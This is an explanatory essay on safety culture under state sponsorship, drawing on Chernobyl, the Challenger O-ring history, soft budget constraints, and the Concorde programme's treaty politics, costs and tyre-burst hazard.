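# Safety culture in state-sponsored technology champions, from Concorde to Fifth Generation computing and sovereign AI labs

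## What are a technology champion and a safety culture?

A technology champion is a company, consortium or project that a government supports with money, orders or protection so that the country has its own supplier. Governments have backed champions in aircraft, computing and telecommunications, and some now back AI developers for the same reason. The question is whether this backing changes how much danger a champion accepts, who sets its deadlines, and how openly people report problems.

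### Champions and their sponsors

The sponsor is the government or ministry that funds the champion and stakes political credit on its success. Support comes in several degrees, which differ mainly in who pays when a project goes wrong. Under state ownership, the government is the shareholder, so taxpayers bear the losses, and ministers often choose the company's leaders. Launch aid is government money for developing a product, which the company repays from sales if the product sells. If a government provides 100 million for a new aircraft and recovers 1 million on each one sold, it gets its money back at the hundredth sale, ignoring interest. If the company sells only forty, the government loses 60 million.

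Guaranteed orders help once the product is ready to sell. The company may pay for development itself, knowing that a state airline, a telephone administration or an army will buy the result. Political favour is the loosest form of support and need not involve money. A minister might promote the company abroad, or the government might keep foreign rivals out of public tenders. A champion can have several of these kinds of support at once, and a sponsor can also bind itself in law, as Britain and France did when they signed a treaty to build the supersonic airliner Concorde. The amount of money is a poor guide to how much pressure a sponsor applies. A minister who has staked a reputation on a cheap project may push harder than one responsible for a large state-owned utility.

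### Where the term "safety culture" came from

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran an electrical test on a reactor at low power with most of its control rods withdrawn, and the reactor exploded. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy. The agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote up the results in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report blamed the accident on a long series of operator errors and broken rules, made worse by features of the reactor. It called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement written procedures but did not define the phrase.

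A definition followed five years later in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. It defines a safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. INSAG-4 says that a plant operator's written policy should make plain that safety overrides production and project schedules if they conflict. It also says that managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages staff to conceal errors. The first questions in its list for judging a safety culture are about governments. They include whether regulators' budgets have kept pace with the industry's growth, whether the state pays for safety research and shares the results, and whether anyone has interfered unduly in technical matters that bear on safety.

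By 2016 the IAEA had removed nuclear plants from its definition of safety culture and referred to "protection and safety" in general, wording that ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces. For aircraft or software, safety culture can be defined more plainly as the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger.

INSAG-7, the IAEA's revised 1992 account of Chernobyl, drew on new information and shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the Soviet nuclear system as a whole. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down first increased its power. This flaw probably played a decisive part in the explosion, although INSAG could not be certain. Soviet specialists had discovered it in 1983 at another plant, Ignalina, but nobody corrected it, and the Soviet delegation did not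 reveal it in Vienna. The staff at Chernobyl also did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type.

INSAG still thought that the operators had acted badly, but it now traced the accident to a deficient safety culture among designers, operators and regulators, and described a regulator too weak to counter pressure for production. All of these bodies belonged to the Soviet state, which makes the case relevant to sponsorship. But the case is hard to interpret, because that state also kept many things secret that had nothing to do with a favoured technology.

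### What a safety culture consists of

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) complained that the IAEA had specified an ideal without the means to achieve it. Reason thought managers could build a safety culture from ordinary practices, and he named four parts. In a reporting culture, people disclose their own errors and near misses. They will do so only in a just culture, which punishes reckless acts but not honest mistakes. In a flexible culture, control passes during an emergency from the usual hierarchy to the people on the spot with the right skills. In a learning culture, people are willing and able to draw the right conclusions from error reports and carry out reforms. Together, these four parts produce an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail.

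Reason's best example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days avoids a fine or licence suspension if the case involved no crime, accident or lack of competence and the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 in the mid-1990s. British Airways promised its crews similar protection. Its pilots more than trebled their rate of reporting between 1990 and 1995, and reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995.

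These figures are good evidence that people report problems when it is safe for them to do so. They are weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents, since a rise in reports doesn't show whether crashes fell, and the British Airways figures include no comparison airline. Reason also pointed out that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident differed by a factor of 42 between the world's safest and most dangerous airlines. He attributed most of this gap to culture, arguing that airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, so something else must explain it. But national wealth and airport equipment could explain a fair part of the gap.

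### How a known fault becomes normal

Reporting a fault does little good if the organisation has already decided that the fault is harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for gradually accepting a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets relied on rubber O-rings to seal the joints between segments.

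The space shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, but on early flights it did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after a later shuttle loss, describes how engineers responded. They studied the first damage, concluded that the joint the rings sealed could tolerate it, and flew again. With that precedent set, they took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and they accepted a wider range of damage after each safe return. In January 1985, after three very cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded one ring and reached its backup. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return.

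It returned a year later. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against any launch below 53°F (12°C). Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* reports that the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and that the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C) on 28 January 1986 and broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan found from the records that the managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them.

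Vaughan's *System Effects* connects this slide to money and organisation. Keeping to the schedule helped NASA secure its yearly funding from Congress. NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but would not delay them for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Nobody hid the O-ring problem, but the way NASA was organised made the verdict on it hard to challenge, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for their analysis, and the internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were supposed to check.

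The presidential commission that investigated Challenger blamed schedule pressure on NASA itself. The Columbia investigators held the White House and Congress partly responsible, because they had accepted ambitious plans and then limited the budget. Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. NASA is also a government agency, not a favoured supplier. Still, the O-ring history offers a plausible account of how a sponsor can affect safety without ever mentioning it.

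### Why a champion may not stop

A firm that covers its own losses has a reason to abandon a bad project. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes how that reason weakens when the firm expects another institution, typically the state, to cover spending beyond its earnings. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint.

Suppose a firm has spent 100 million on a product, and finishing it will cost another 50 million but bring in only 30 million of sales. The first 100 million is gone either way, so going on loses another 20 million. Going on also keeps the design team together and protects the managers' jobs, which the managers value at 5 million. A firm that must bear the loss itself stops, because the loss exceeds the 5 million benefit. But if its managers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the state will cover the loss, they expect the firm to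 lose only 2 million, so they go on, even though someone must still bear the full 20 million. With these numbers, they go on whenever they put the chance of rescue above 75 per cent.

A sponsor may intend to be strict and still give in. Once a project is in trouble, the money already spent cannot be recovered, and spending a little more can look worthwhile. The firm expects this from the start. Private lenders face the same temptation, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) treats it as a problem in market economies as well as socialist ones.

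*Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017) gives another reason for officials to hide bad news. In Guriev's model, a politician pays an official a bonus if a state-owned firm succeeds. The firm's first investment fails, and the official sees this before the politician does. Closing or selling the firm would reveal the failure and end any hope of the bonus, so the official gives the firm more money and hopes for better luck. Because the firm expects this, it makes less effort from the start. The model is purely theoretical, and the result holds only for some parameter values, but it predicts trouble where an official reports on the progress of a project that their own career depends on.

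### Losing money and hurting people

This economics does not cover injury. Programme risk is the chance that a project is late, over budget or does not work. A hazard is something that can injure or harm people, whether or not the project succeeds. A computer project can use up its whole budget without hurting anyone, while Chernobyl's reactor 4 was hazardous despite appearing to perform well. The IAEA's first report called it the most successful unit of its type, with three good years of operation before the accident.

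Proving that state support wastes money therefore does not prove that it endangers anyone. The two can be connected, for example when a late project cuts tests to save time, but that connection needs evidence in each case.

### How a sponsor could affect safety

Sponsorship could act on safety through three channels: risk tolerance, deadlines and openness. Each can carry harm or help.

Risk tolerance is how much hazard the champion, and the authority that checks it, will accept. It may rise when refusing to approve the product would embarrass the government that appoints the inspectors. Soviet authorities approved Chernobyl's reactor type although it failed many of their own design requirements. A sponsor can also lower it by paying for a redesign, a longer test programme, or a regulator with enough competent staff to argue back. A private firm short of cash may skip all of these.

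Deadlines do harm when they are set by anniversaries, elections or budget votes instead of the state of the work. But private firms also face deadlines from rivals, banks and customers, so the fair comparison is between the sponsor's deadlines and the market's. A soft budget constraint could even protect people. A champion that expects to be rescued can spend an extra year on a dangerous fault when the same delay would bankrupt an unsupported competitor, but whether it does depends on whether the sponsor will accept the delay.

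A sponsor whose reputation is at stake has a motive to keep failures quiet, and may be able to use secrecy laws to do so. But public funding also gives legislators and auditors grounds to demand the results, and governments have sometimes funded openness themselves. A federal agency runs the safety reporting scheme for American pilots, and official inquiries into both space shuttle accidents published NASA's failings.

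Four questions help to find these effects in any particular case.

1. **Who sets the date?** It matters whether the engineers can move it, and what happens to their careers or their funding if they do.
2. **Who can stop the work?** Cancelling a programme and halting one flight, test or release are separate powers. Morton Thiokol's engineers could advise against a launch, but their managers could overrule them.
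3. **Who hears bad news?** A warning may pass through several layers, each relying on the analysis of the one below, and reach the top as a minor item.
4. **Who may publish it?** If an outside investigator needs the consent of the sponsor or the champion, silence tells the public very little. INSAG wrote its first account of Chernobyl from what the Soviet delegation chose to present, and had to revise it six years later.

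## Why could Britain and France not stop Concorde?

Concorde was an airliner that carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. Britain and France developed it together from 1962, and their national airlines flew it from 1976 until 2003. For most of the decade after 1964, British ministers doubted that it would ever pay and looked for a way to leave the project, but they never found one they were willing to use.

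### From a study to a treaty

In March 1959 a committee of British officials, airlines and aircraft firms recommended building a supersonic airliner to cross the Atlantic. Its chairman, Morien Morgan, warned that if detailed work did not start fairly soon, Britain would never regain a competitive position. The Cabinet hoped to share the work with the United States, but American officials wanted a faster aircraft made of steel. *The Road to Concorde* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) traces the agreement with France to this reluctance and to Britain's decision to apply to join the Common Market.

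Britain's commitment to France then grew quickly. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), a history that includes recollections from ministers, officials and engineers, reports that the draft agreement of July 1962 covered only further feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November the draft covered designing an aircraft, and the agreement the two governments signed on 29 November covered producing it as well.

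The Cabinet expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, which the two countries would share equally. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, would put in money of their own. By the Chancellor's count, the British firms would spend about £16 million on plant and on learning to build the aircraft, but the state would pay all other British costs.

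BOAC told ministers that on commercial grounds it would rather wait and order whichever supersonic airliner looked most likely to succeed. The government therefore agreed to underwrite the airline's commitment. BOAC would act as if it had decided to buy, order four to six aircraft in 1964, and make its real decision around the end of 1966. If it then decided not to buy, the government would take over commitments of about £10 million. One purpose was to make other airlines take Concorde seriously, so the government was underwriting a show of demand by an airline that preferred to wait.

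R. A. Butler, who chaired the Cabinet committee on the project, reached no conclusion. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet secretariat, remembered Butler predicting that ministers would approve Concorde and "rue it". In Baldwin's account the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by refusing to let President de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

The treaty's seven short articles divided the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, but included no break clause setting terms on which either country could withdraw. A minister later confirmed this to Parliament and added that the treaty did not define how large a change would count as a redesign (Hansard, 1973).

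Christopher Benjamin, an official, later searched the records to find out how the exit clause came to be left out, but found nothing. He did remember Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had conducted most of the negotiations, telling him that nobody could begin something so big with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the French usually backed out. Tony Benn, later the minister in charge, recalled in FlightGlobal that Macmillan had insisted on the omission for much the same reason. Aubrey Jones, who first proposed a joint aircraft to France in 1959, had hoped that a foreign partner would make it harder for the Treasury to cancel. These are memories from decades later, but they agree that Britain left out the exit clause on purpose, mainly to hold France to the agreement.

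### Racing the Americans

Butler's committee thought the United States might have an airliner flying at three times the speed of sound by about 1975, or might bring out a rival to Concorde even sooner. The British sales estimate of about 170 aircraft assumed early American competition. Ministers expected to sell more if the Americans came late, so each year of lead seemed to be worth money.

Britain and France partly created their race with the United States to build a supersonic airliner. According to Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, President Kennedy committed the United States to building one in June 1963, a few months after Pan Am, the leading American airline, began to consider ordering Concordes. A year later a British official advised the Prime Minister that if Concorde were dropped, the Americans would probably go ahead in a "more leisurely way". The American programme still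 gave Britain and France a reason to hurry until Congress stopped funding it in March 1971.

Some of the people who worked on Concorde told Owen that the need to stay ahead had led to hasty decisions, and that many early estimates of cost and weight were simplistic. The design left little room for such errors. The aircraft weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off, of which half was fuel and only about 6 per cent was payload. Nick Gardner, who prepared cost estimates for the government, described how a small increase in weight could lead to further increases. A heavier aircraft needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the thin wing. The engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased drag. The aircraft then needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry it, which again required larger wheels. By Gardner's count, weight growth forced the engineers to redesign Concorde completely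 at least twice.

Peter Champion was an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), which built the British share of the airframe. In 1967 he used the history of other projects to forecast Concorde's final weight, cost and dates. Colleagues called his paper "dangerous nonsense", and the managing director telephoned him one Friday evening and told him to tear it up. Over the following months the managing director came to accept the analysis. Champion's weight forecast was about 1 per cent too low. The story rests on Champion's own account, but it suggests that bad news met resistance inside BAC before it could reach ministers.

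### The attempts to leave

By June 1964 the estimated cost had reached at least £275 million. In The National Archives' *Briefing notes* (1964), an official told the new Conservative Prime Minister, Alec Douglas-Home, that the rational course would probably be to drop the project. No more than £30 million to £50 million would have been spent by the end of the year, and Britain could write off its half. But Concorde had become such a symbol of modernisation that the official did not think dropping it was "practical politics". The Cabinet agreed on 25 June and planned another review for later in the year, but Labour won the general election before it could take place.

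On 26 October, days after taking office, the new government published a statement promising to cut "prestige projects" and saying it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently. Roy Jenkins, the Minister of Aviation, had learned of the plan only the day before the Cabinet approved it. He argued against acting without consulting France, lost, and then had to go to Paris to explain the decision.

France did not agree to cancel. The British government's law officers advised that if France sued over the treaty at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million. Denza, who researched the figure, explained that it was based on the principle that a country that withdrew unlawfully had to compensate its partner for its losses. If France finished Concorde alone, Britain could have to pay half the cost of an entirely French aircraft. In January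 1965 the government gave way and told Parliament that it would stand by the treaty.

It is uncertain whether France would have sued. Jenkins later received hints, which he could not fully verify, that France had been about to accept cancellation. He believed a confidential approach would have led to "a quiet funeral". Handel Davies, a senior official who dealt with his French counterparts at the time, was certain that French officials meant to go to court. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde from 1969, heard many years later that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose.

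The treaty helped protect Concorde. In 1965 the same government cancelled three British military aircraft that had no such agreement behind them. One of them, the TSR-2 bomber, was to have shared its engine with Concorde, so its cancellation left the Concorde programme with the whole cost of developing the engine. The cuts gave ministers another reason to keep Concorde, because Jenkins thought that ending all four projects within six months would have damaged the aircraft industry too much.

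When ministers reconsidered cancelling Concorde in January 1968, they expected to save about £200 million, but they might have to pay France up to £200 million in damages and British firms about £50 million in cancellation charges. Some ministers still wanted to withdraw, since the savings would come at once and the damages probably not for three years. Others replied that this amounted to forcing France to lend Britain the money. The Cabinet decided to wait until 1969, at a cost of about another £100 million. If technical problems had made the aircraft almost unsaleable by then, Britain might be able to withdraw lawfully.

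To prepare for that, the Cabinet asked Benn to seek French agreement to conditions for continuing, preferably a minimum number of firm orders. In September 1968 Benn and the French transport minister, Jean Chamant, exchanged letters stating that they must judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. By the end of 1969, Sakade reports, the two governments disagreed about what the letters meant. Britain thought a project with no commercial future should end, while France wanted to continue regardless of the cost forecasts.

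The first Concorde prototype took off from Toulouse in March 1969, and two weeks later the attorney general advised the government on its chances of cancelling. The flight influenced that advice, according to FlightGlobal's *RETROSPECTIVE*. Britain's best legal hope was to show that the technical problems were too great, which was harder to argue once the aircraft had flown. The flight also gave supporters a visible achievement to set against the forecasts. When cancellation came up again in 1974, a speaker in the House of Lords pointed to the six aircraft that had flown and the 21,000 people working on the programme in Britain, and could not believe that either government meant to end it (Hansard, 1974).

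Edward Heath's Conservative government, elected in 1970, had no more faith in Concorde's economics. In September 1970 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, advised ministers that they should expect to lose any further money they spent, even if they wrote off everything already spent. But Heath was negotiating Britain's entry into the European Economic Community and did not want a quarrel with France. He postponed the decision twice, and in December 1971 the Cabinet decided to support the project fully, though it refused to pay for a larger version.

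### The settlement of July 1974

In January 1973 Pan Am announced that it would not buy Concorde, and other airlines followed. By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had almost disappeared. The committee considered this a "fundamental change of circumstance", the legal ground for withdrawal that British ministers had sought for years.

Labour returned to power that March. Denis Healey, the Chancellor, told the Cabinet that the economic case for cancelling was overwhelming, and the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, sensed that most ministers agreed. But officials thought a French lawsuit likely, and the Lord Chancellor warned of serious political damage even without one, so ministers held off, preferring to cancel with French consent. On 26 June Wilson asked Jacques Chirac, the French Prime Minister, how he would respond if Britain proposed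 abandoning the project, and Chirac said he would refuse.

Britain could not withdraw, so Wilson then tried to limit the loss. France wanted to build three more aircraft beyond the 16 the governments had already authorised. On 19 July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to finish the 16 and commit to nothing further. One British official recalled the two leaders settling this in 15 minutes, but Cabinet papers show that ministers had spent weeks preparing the cap of 16 as their fallback.

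The two countries were still tied together in 1982, when British ministers were considering whether to stop paying for Concorde's technical support. Margaret Thatcher wrote in the margin of a letter that if the French kept theirs going, "we shall have to". The note appears in the file list of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Parliament (Select Committee report on future of Concorde aircraft)* (2013).

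### The missing break points

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee investigated Concorde in 1973 and identified two main reasons why officials had struggled to contain its cost. The project was exceptionally speculative, and the governments had committed themselves to completing it in a single stage, without break points. A break point is a planned stage at which a sponsor can withdraw without breaching its commitments. Britain and France could, for instance, have agreed to build two prototypes and then decided separately whether to produce the aircraft. In November 1964, Jenkins had suggested renegotiating the treaty along those lines.

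Without such stages, officials could do little about rising costs. Edmund Dell, the committee's acting chairman, explained to MPs that once the engineers of both countries agreed that a change was necessary to meet the specification, the government had to pay for it or stop the whole project (Hansard, 1973). The manufacturers' risks were limited but the government's were not, so the firms could profit while the state made a loss. Ministers had originally expected the firms to finance production themselves. They admitted in 1966 that this would not happen, offered a production loan of £125 million in 1968, and raised it to £350 million in 1972. This is close to what Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

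The committee also objected to secrecy. It had seen confidential estimates that the government would not publish. The government said that disclosing them would weaken its bargaining position with the manufacturers and the airlines. Asterisks replaced some of the figures in the published report. Dell replied that any savings from secrecy were small compared with the public's interest in a project that now cost six times its original estimate.

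Sir Richard Thompson, another member of the committee, doubted that break points were realistic. He thought a project with such get-out clauses would probably never have started. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence of leaving them out, because Gardner recalled that no economic appraisal had ever shown any chance of Concorde recovering its development cost.

### What it cost and who bought it

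By 1967, sixteen airlines had placed 74 "options" on Concorde, which only reserved places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards, who ran BAC, called them "phoney orders". Even so, Hansard's *Concorde Aircraft Bill* records that MPs heard in late 1972 that sales had "got off to a good start". BOAC and Air France had ordered nine aircraft, and the Chinese and Iranian airlines had signed preliminary agreements. Pan Am withdrew weeks later, and only Britain's and France's own airlines ever took any.

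The factories built 16 production aircraft, and British Airways (BOAC's successor) and Air France received seven each. Owen describes these 14 as, in effect, presents. Jock Lowe, who managed Concorde for British Airways, disagreed because the airline had paid £160 million for its first five. But in 1979 the government let the airline write off their cost in return for 80 per cent of any future surplus, and no surplus appeared. In 1984 British Airways paid to end that arrangement and took over the support costs.

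Concorde's total cost depends on what one counts. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019) puts it at over £1.3 billion, against an early estimate of £70 million. Owen gives over £1.7 billion, against £170 million in 1962, and puts the British taxpayer's share at about £880 million. A minister had already given MPs the £880 million figure in July 1974 for spending up to then, so the totals evidently use different prices and dates. Inflation, the devaluation of the pound and the redesigns account for part of the growth. Owen also notes that such overruns were not exceptional among European aerospace projects of the time.

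### Was it a fallacy to continue?

The "Concorde fallacy" is another name for the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because one has already spent money on it. That money cannot be recovered, so only future costs and benefits should affect the decision. Thompson described the mistake to MPs in 1973, saying that after a time people argue that so much money has gone into a project that nobody can think of going back.

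According to figures Benn published in March 1974 (Hansard, 1974), Britain had spent £405 million of its £535 million share of the development cost, with £130 million still to spend. Stopping immediately would cost another £80 million in contract charges, redundancy and unemployment payments. Finishing the 16 aircraft would cost £205 million if airlines bought all but two of them, or £245 million if they bought only the nine already on order. Both estimates for finishing include £90 million of investment by state-owned British Airways.

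Counting only the costs still to come, stopping was £125 million to £165 million cheaper than finishing. Continuing in order to avoid wasting the £405 million already spent would be the sunk cost fallacy, because Benn expected to recover none of the development cost even if Concorde was finished.

However, Benn's figures left out any damages Britain might owe France. The attorney general had estimated these in 1970 at £40 million to £230 million, and including them can reverse the answer.

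| British costs, £ million | Stop in 1974 | Finish 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Development money already spent | 405 | 405 |
| Further cost, no damages | 80 | 205 to 245 |
| Further cost, damages of 40 | 120 | 205 to 245 |
| Further cost, damages of 230 | 310 | 205 to 245 |

Leaving was cheaper than staying if the damages were less than £125 million, and more expensive if they were more than £165 million. Between those figures, the cheaper choice depended on sales. The comparison is rough because the damages are in 1970 prices and the other figures are in 1974 prices. It also omits the £110 million that British Airways expected to lose by flying Concorde for ten years, which would strengthen the case for leaving.

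The choice was even closer on the figures ministers saw in 1968. Cancelling would save about £200 million and cost £50 million in charges to British firms, leaving £150 million before any damages. If the damages were £200 million, cancelling would save money on average only if the chance of paying them was below 75 per cent. The law officers expected Britain to lose in court, so the main doubt was whether France would sue. A minister who was fairly sure France would sue could choose to continue without committing a fallacy.

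Historians disagree about whether cancelling Concorde would actually have cost more than continuing. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A treaty too far?*, describe how Labour came to believe in 1964 that it probably would. Sakade concludes from the negotiations of the 1970s that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty for cancelling would have, but does not give the two totals. Both could be right about their own period, since the cost of finishing and the likely damages changed from year to year.

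The Cabinet records contain little evidence that ministers were trying to rescue money already spent. They mostly compared future costs, and wanted to protect jobs, the aircraft industry and relations with Europe. Their worse mistake was to keep waiting. Cancelling in 1964 would have meant writing off only £15 million to £25 million for Britain's half of the spending. By 1974 Britain had spent about £405 million on development at that year's prices. Each delay made finishing look cheaper by comparison because less remained to be paid, so a government could weigh future costs correctly at every review and still complete a project it should never have begun.

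### What the money does not settle

Concorde is strong evidence that sponsorship can prolong programme risk, but much weaker evidence that it increases hazard. The race with the Americans encouraged haste in the early design, but the sponsors later accepted long delays. In 1969 they expected the aircraft to be certified airworthy in 1973, and by 1973 they expected this in 1975. They also paid for an unusually long programme of flight tests. The weak control over spending that worried the Public Accounts Committee could even have helped safety, since officials had little power to refuse changes the engineers thought essential.

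In the Cabinet papers that Owen reprints, ministers argued about money, law, noise and diplomacy, but rarely about accidents. The 1962 paper did discuss cosmic radiation at high altitude. Aircrew would have to be classed as radiation workers, and passengers might occasionally need a medical check after a solar flare. The paper treated these precautions mainly as making the aircraft less economical to run.

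## How was Concorde proved safe, and why did its tyre hazard last?

Ministers argued about Concorde's cost for a decade, but they left its safety to the airworthiness authorities of Britain and France. These authorities certify a design when they formally find that it meets published safety requirements. When work on Concorde began, nobody had published requirements for a supersonic airliner, so the authorities had to write them.

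### New rules for a new kind of aircraft

The Air Registration Board, which then handled airworthiness in Britain, started studying supersonic airliners in 1956, six years before the treaty. *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971) traces the joint Anglo-French rules to a committee the board formed in early 1960. The rules became known as the TSS Standards, from the French *transport supersonique*, and engineers designed the airframe to meet them, according to *Concorde Structural Features* (1971). According to *The Airworthiness Certification of Concorde*, the aircraft had to be at least as safe when it entered service as the subsonic jets of the time. American officials also helped to draft and apply the requirements.

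Britain and France each issued a certificate, so in law their Concordes were two different models. *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse (95)*, by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes this arrangement and adds that in practice the two authorities supervised the aircraft together. Concorde had to satisfy two authorities instead of one, but both came from the countries that were paying for it.

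The Americans were under no such pressure. Brian Trubshaw, who directed flight testing in Britain, described the prototype's metal visor at the 1998 seminar that Owen edited. Once the pilots raised it after take-off, they could not see ahead properly. The visor met the vision requirements for supersonic airliners, but an American official told Trubshaw over a whisky that the United States would never certify it, because the airline pilots' association would object. Trubshaw said a transparent visor then became possible "almost overnight". This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that the outside authority caught a problem the sponsors' rules had allowed.

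### Heat, fatigue and 5,500 hours in the air

At twice the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft's skin. The skin expands before the structure inside it and cools first when the aircraft slows down, so each flight strains the metal in a way that subsonic flight does not. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, Britain's government aviation research centre, put a full-size airframe in a rig at Farnborough that repeatedly heated, cooled and loaded it. The test was meant to age this airframe faster than any Concorde in service, so that cracks would appear on the ground first.

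The flight-test programme was also very large. In *Proving the Concorde* (1969), the British Aircraft Corporation promised the most intensive testing ever organised for a civil aircraft. *Concorde Flight Testing* (1991) puts the total at about 5,500 flying hours over six and a half years. Airbus needed just over 2,600 hours to test and certify the A350-900, a modern long-haul jet.

The difference partly reflects how much was new about Concorde. Trubshaw's teams also had to do many of the tests several times because the production aircraft differed from the prototypes.

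Tests that proved the designers wrong are better evidence of careful work. The designers had seen no need to allow for surges in the engine's high-pressure compressor, when the airflow breaks down and sends a pressure wave forward. Peter Baker, a test pilot, recalled in Owen that such surges turned out to be quite likely, and that early worst-case estimates gave the structure only 83 per cent of the strength it would need. Test crews then overfuelled an engine to cause surges. The loads were lower than the worst predictions, but engineers still strengthened some of the structure.

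The shape of the prototype's wing also caused all four engines to surge unexpectedly when pilots pushed the nose down at Mach 2. Dudley Collard, an aerodynamicist on the French side, said finding and testing a new leading edge added about a year to the flight testing of the engine intakes. The sponsors accepted this delay, as they accepted others.

The rules for tyres were weaker. The TSS Standards required designers to protect the equipment around the landing gear so that a burst tyre would not endanger the aircraft. The authorities checked this on one aircraft in October 1973 and had no comments. Manufacturers also had to show that a tyre filled with water could withstand four times its normal pressure. But the rules did not require anyone to destroy a tyre at speed and measure the size and weight of the pieces. BEA points out that the rules for ordinary airliners had the same gap, and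 that Concorde's tyres faced tougher load tests than most. The authorities had therefore not relaxed the tyre rules to help a favoured project.

### How often the tyres failed

Concorde's wing gave little lift at low speed, so the aircraft had to reach nearly 370 km/h before its pilots raised the nose. Each main tyre carried about 25 tonnes. BEA counted 57 cases of tyres bursting or losing pressure between 1976 and the accident in July 2000. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and six of those twelve involved a pierced tank. None caused a fire. Another 21 reports, all from a single source, gave no details and did not mention damage to the structure or tanks.

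Over the whole period, Concorde's tyres failed about once every 1,500 flights. The Airbus A340, a long-haul subsonic airliner, had a tyre failure about once every 100,000 flights, though BEA warned that airlines do not report every failure. Concorde's record improved considerably, as the take-off figures show.

| Period | Flights | Tyre failures on take-off | Failures per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
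| 1976–1981 | 24,052 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 1982–1994 | 42,628 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 1995–2000 | 17,261 | 1 | 0.6 |

At the rate of the first six years, the fleet would have had about 23 failures on take-off between 1982 and 1994, but it had eight. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it followed the introduction of stronger wheels and tyres. The later fall is much less certain because it is based on a single event.

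### The warning at Washington

On 14 June 1979 an Air France Concorde began its take-off from Washington's Dulles airport with a flat tyre. According to BEA's *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC operated by Air France*, running flat destroyed that tyre, and the extra load then made the one beside it fail. Debris from the tyres and wheels made about 20 small holes in the wing and fuselage.

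Three of the holes were in fuel tanks, where the skin was only 1.2 mm thick. A piece of rubber had made one of these three holes. Fuel leaked out at about 4 kg a second. The crew lost one hydraulic system and could not retract the landing gear, but they landed safely at Dulles 24 minutes after leaving.

Aérospatiale, the French manufacturer, then studied what burst tyres could do. It concluded that the risk was higher, and its consequences worse, than the authorities had assumed at certification. They had expected two tyres to burst together less than once in ten million flying hours, but Aérospatiale now put the figure between once in 100,000 hours and once in ten million. BEA states that no double burst occurred after 1979, but its list includes one at New York in August 1981. Two double bursts in the fleet's 235,000 flying hours is about one in 118,000, roughly 85 times the maximum rate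 expected at certification.

The engineers still thought the risk of fire was limited, mainly because the holes and the leak at Washington had been small. They also reasoned that debris entering a tank could not ignite the fuel, and that fuel leaking from some tanks would flow back under the wing without meeting anything hot enough to light it. But fuel from tank 5 in the left wing or tank 8 in the right could collect in the landing-gear bay, where the electrical wiring could ignite it. At Washington, debris had torn two electrical connectors out of the left landing gear's wiring.

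### What the authorities ordered

Most of the measures proposed after Washington became compulsory in two stages:

- **January 1981:** a system to detect low pressure in the main tyres, and better protection for the hydraulics of the normal brakes.
- **May 1982:** an improved version of the detector, an inspection of the main wheels and tyres before every take-off, stronger wheels, and tyres able to carry twice their normal load. The usual requirement was one and a half times.

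Engineers also considered reinforcing the underside of the wing. In 1980 a French government test centre ran trials to check whether the structure would hold if debris pierced it directly. The trials, together with studies of tyre debris, led to the conclusion that the wing needed no protection.

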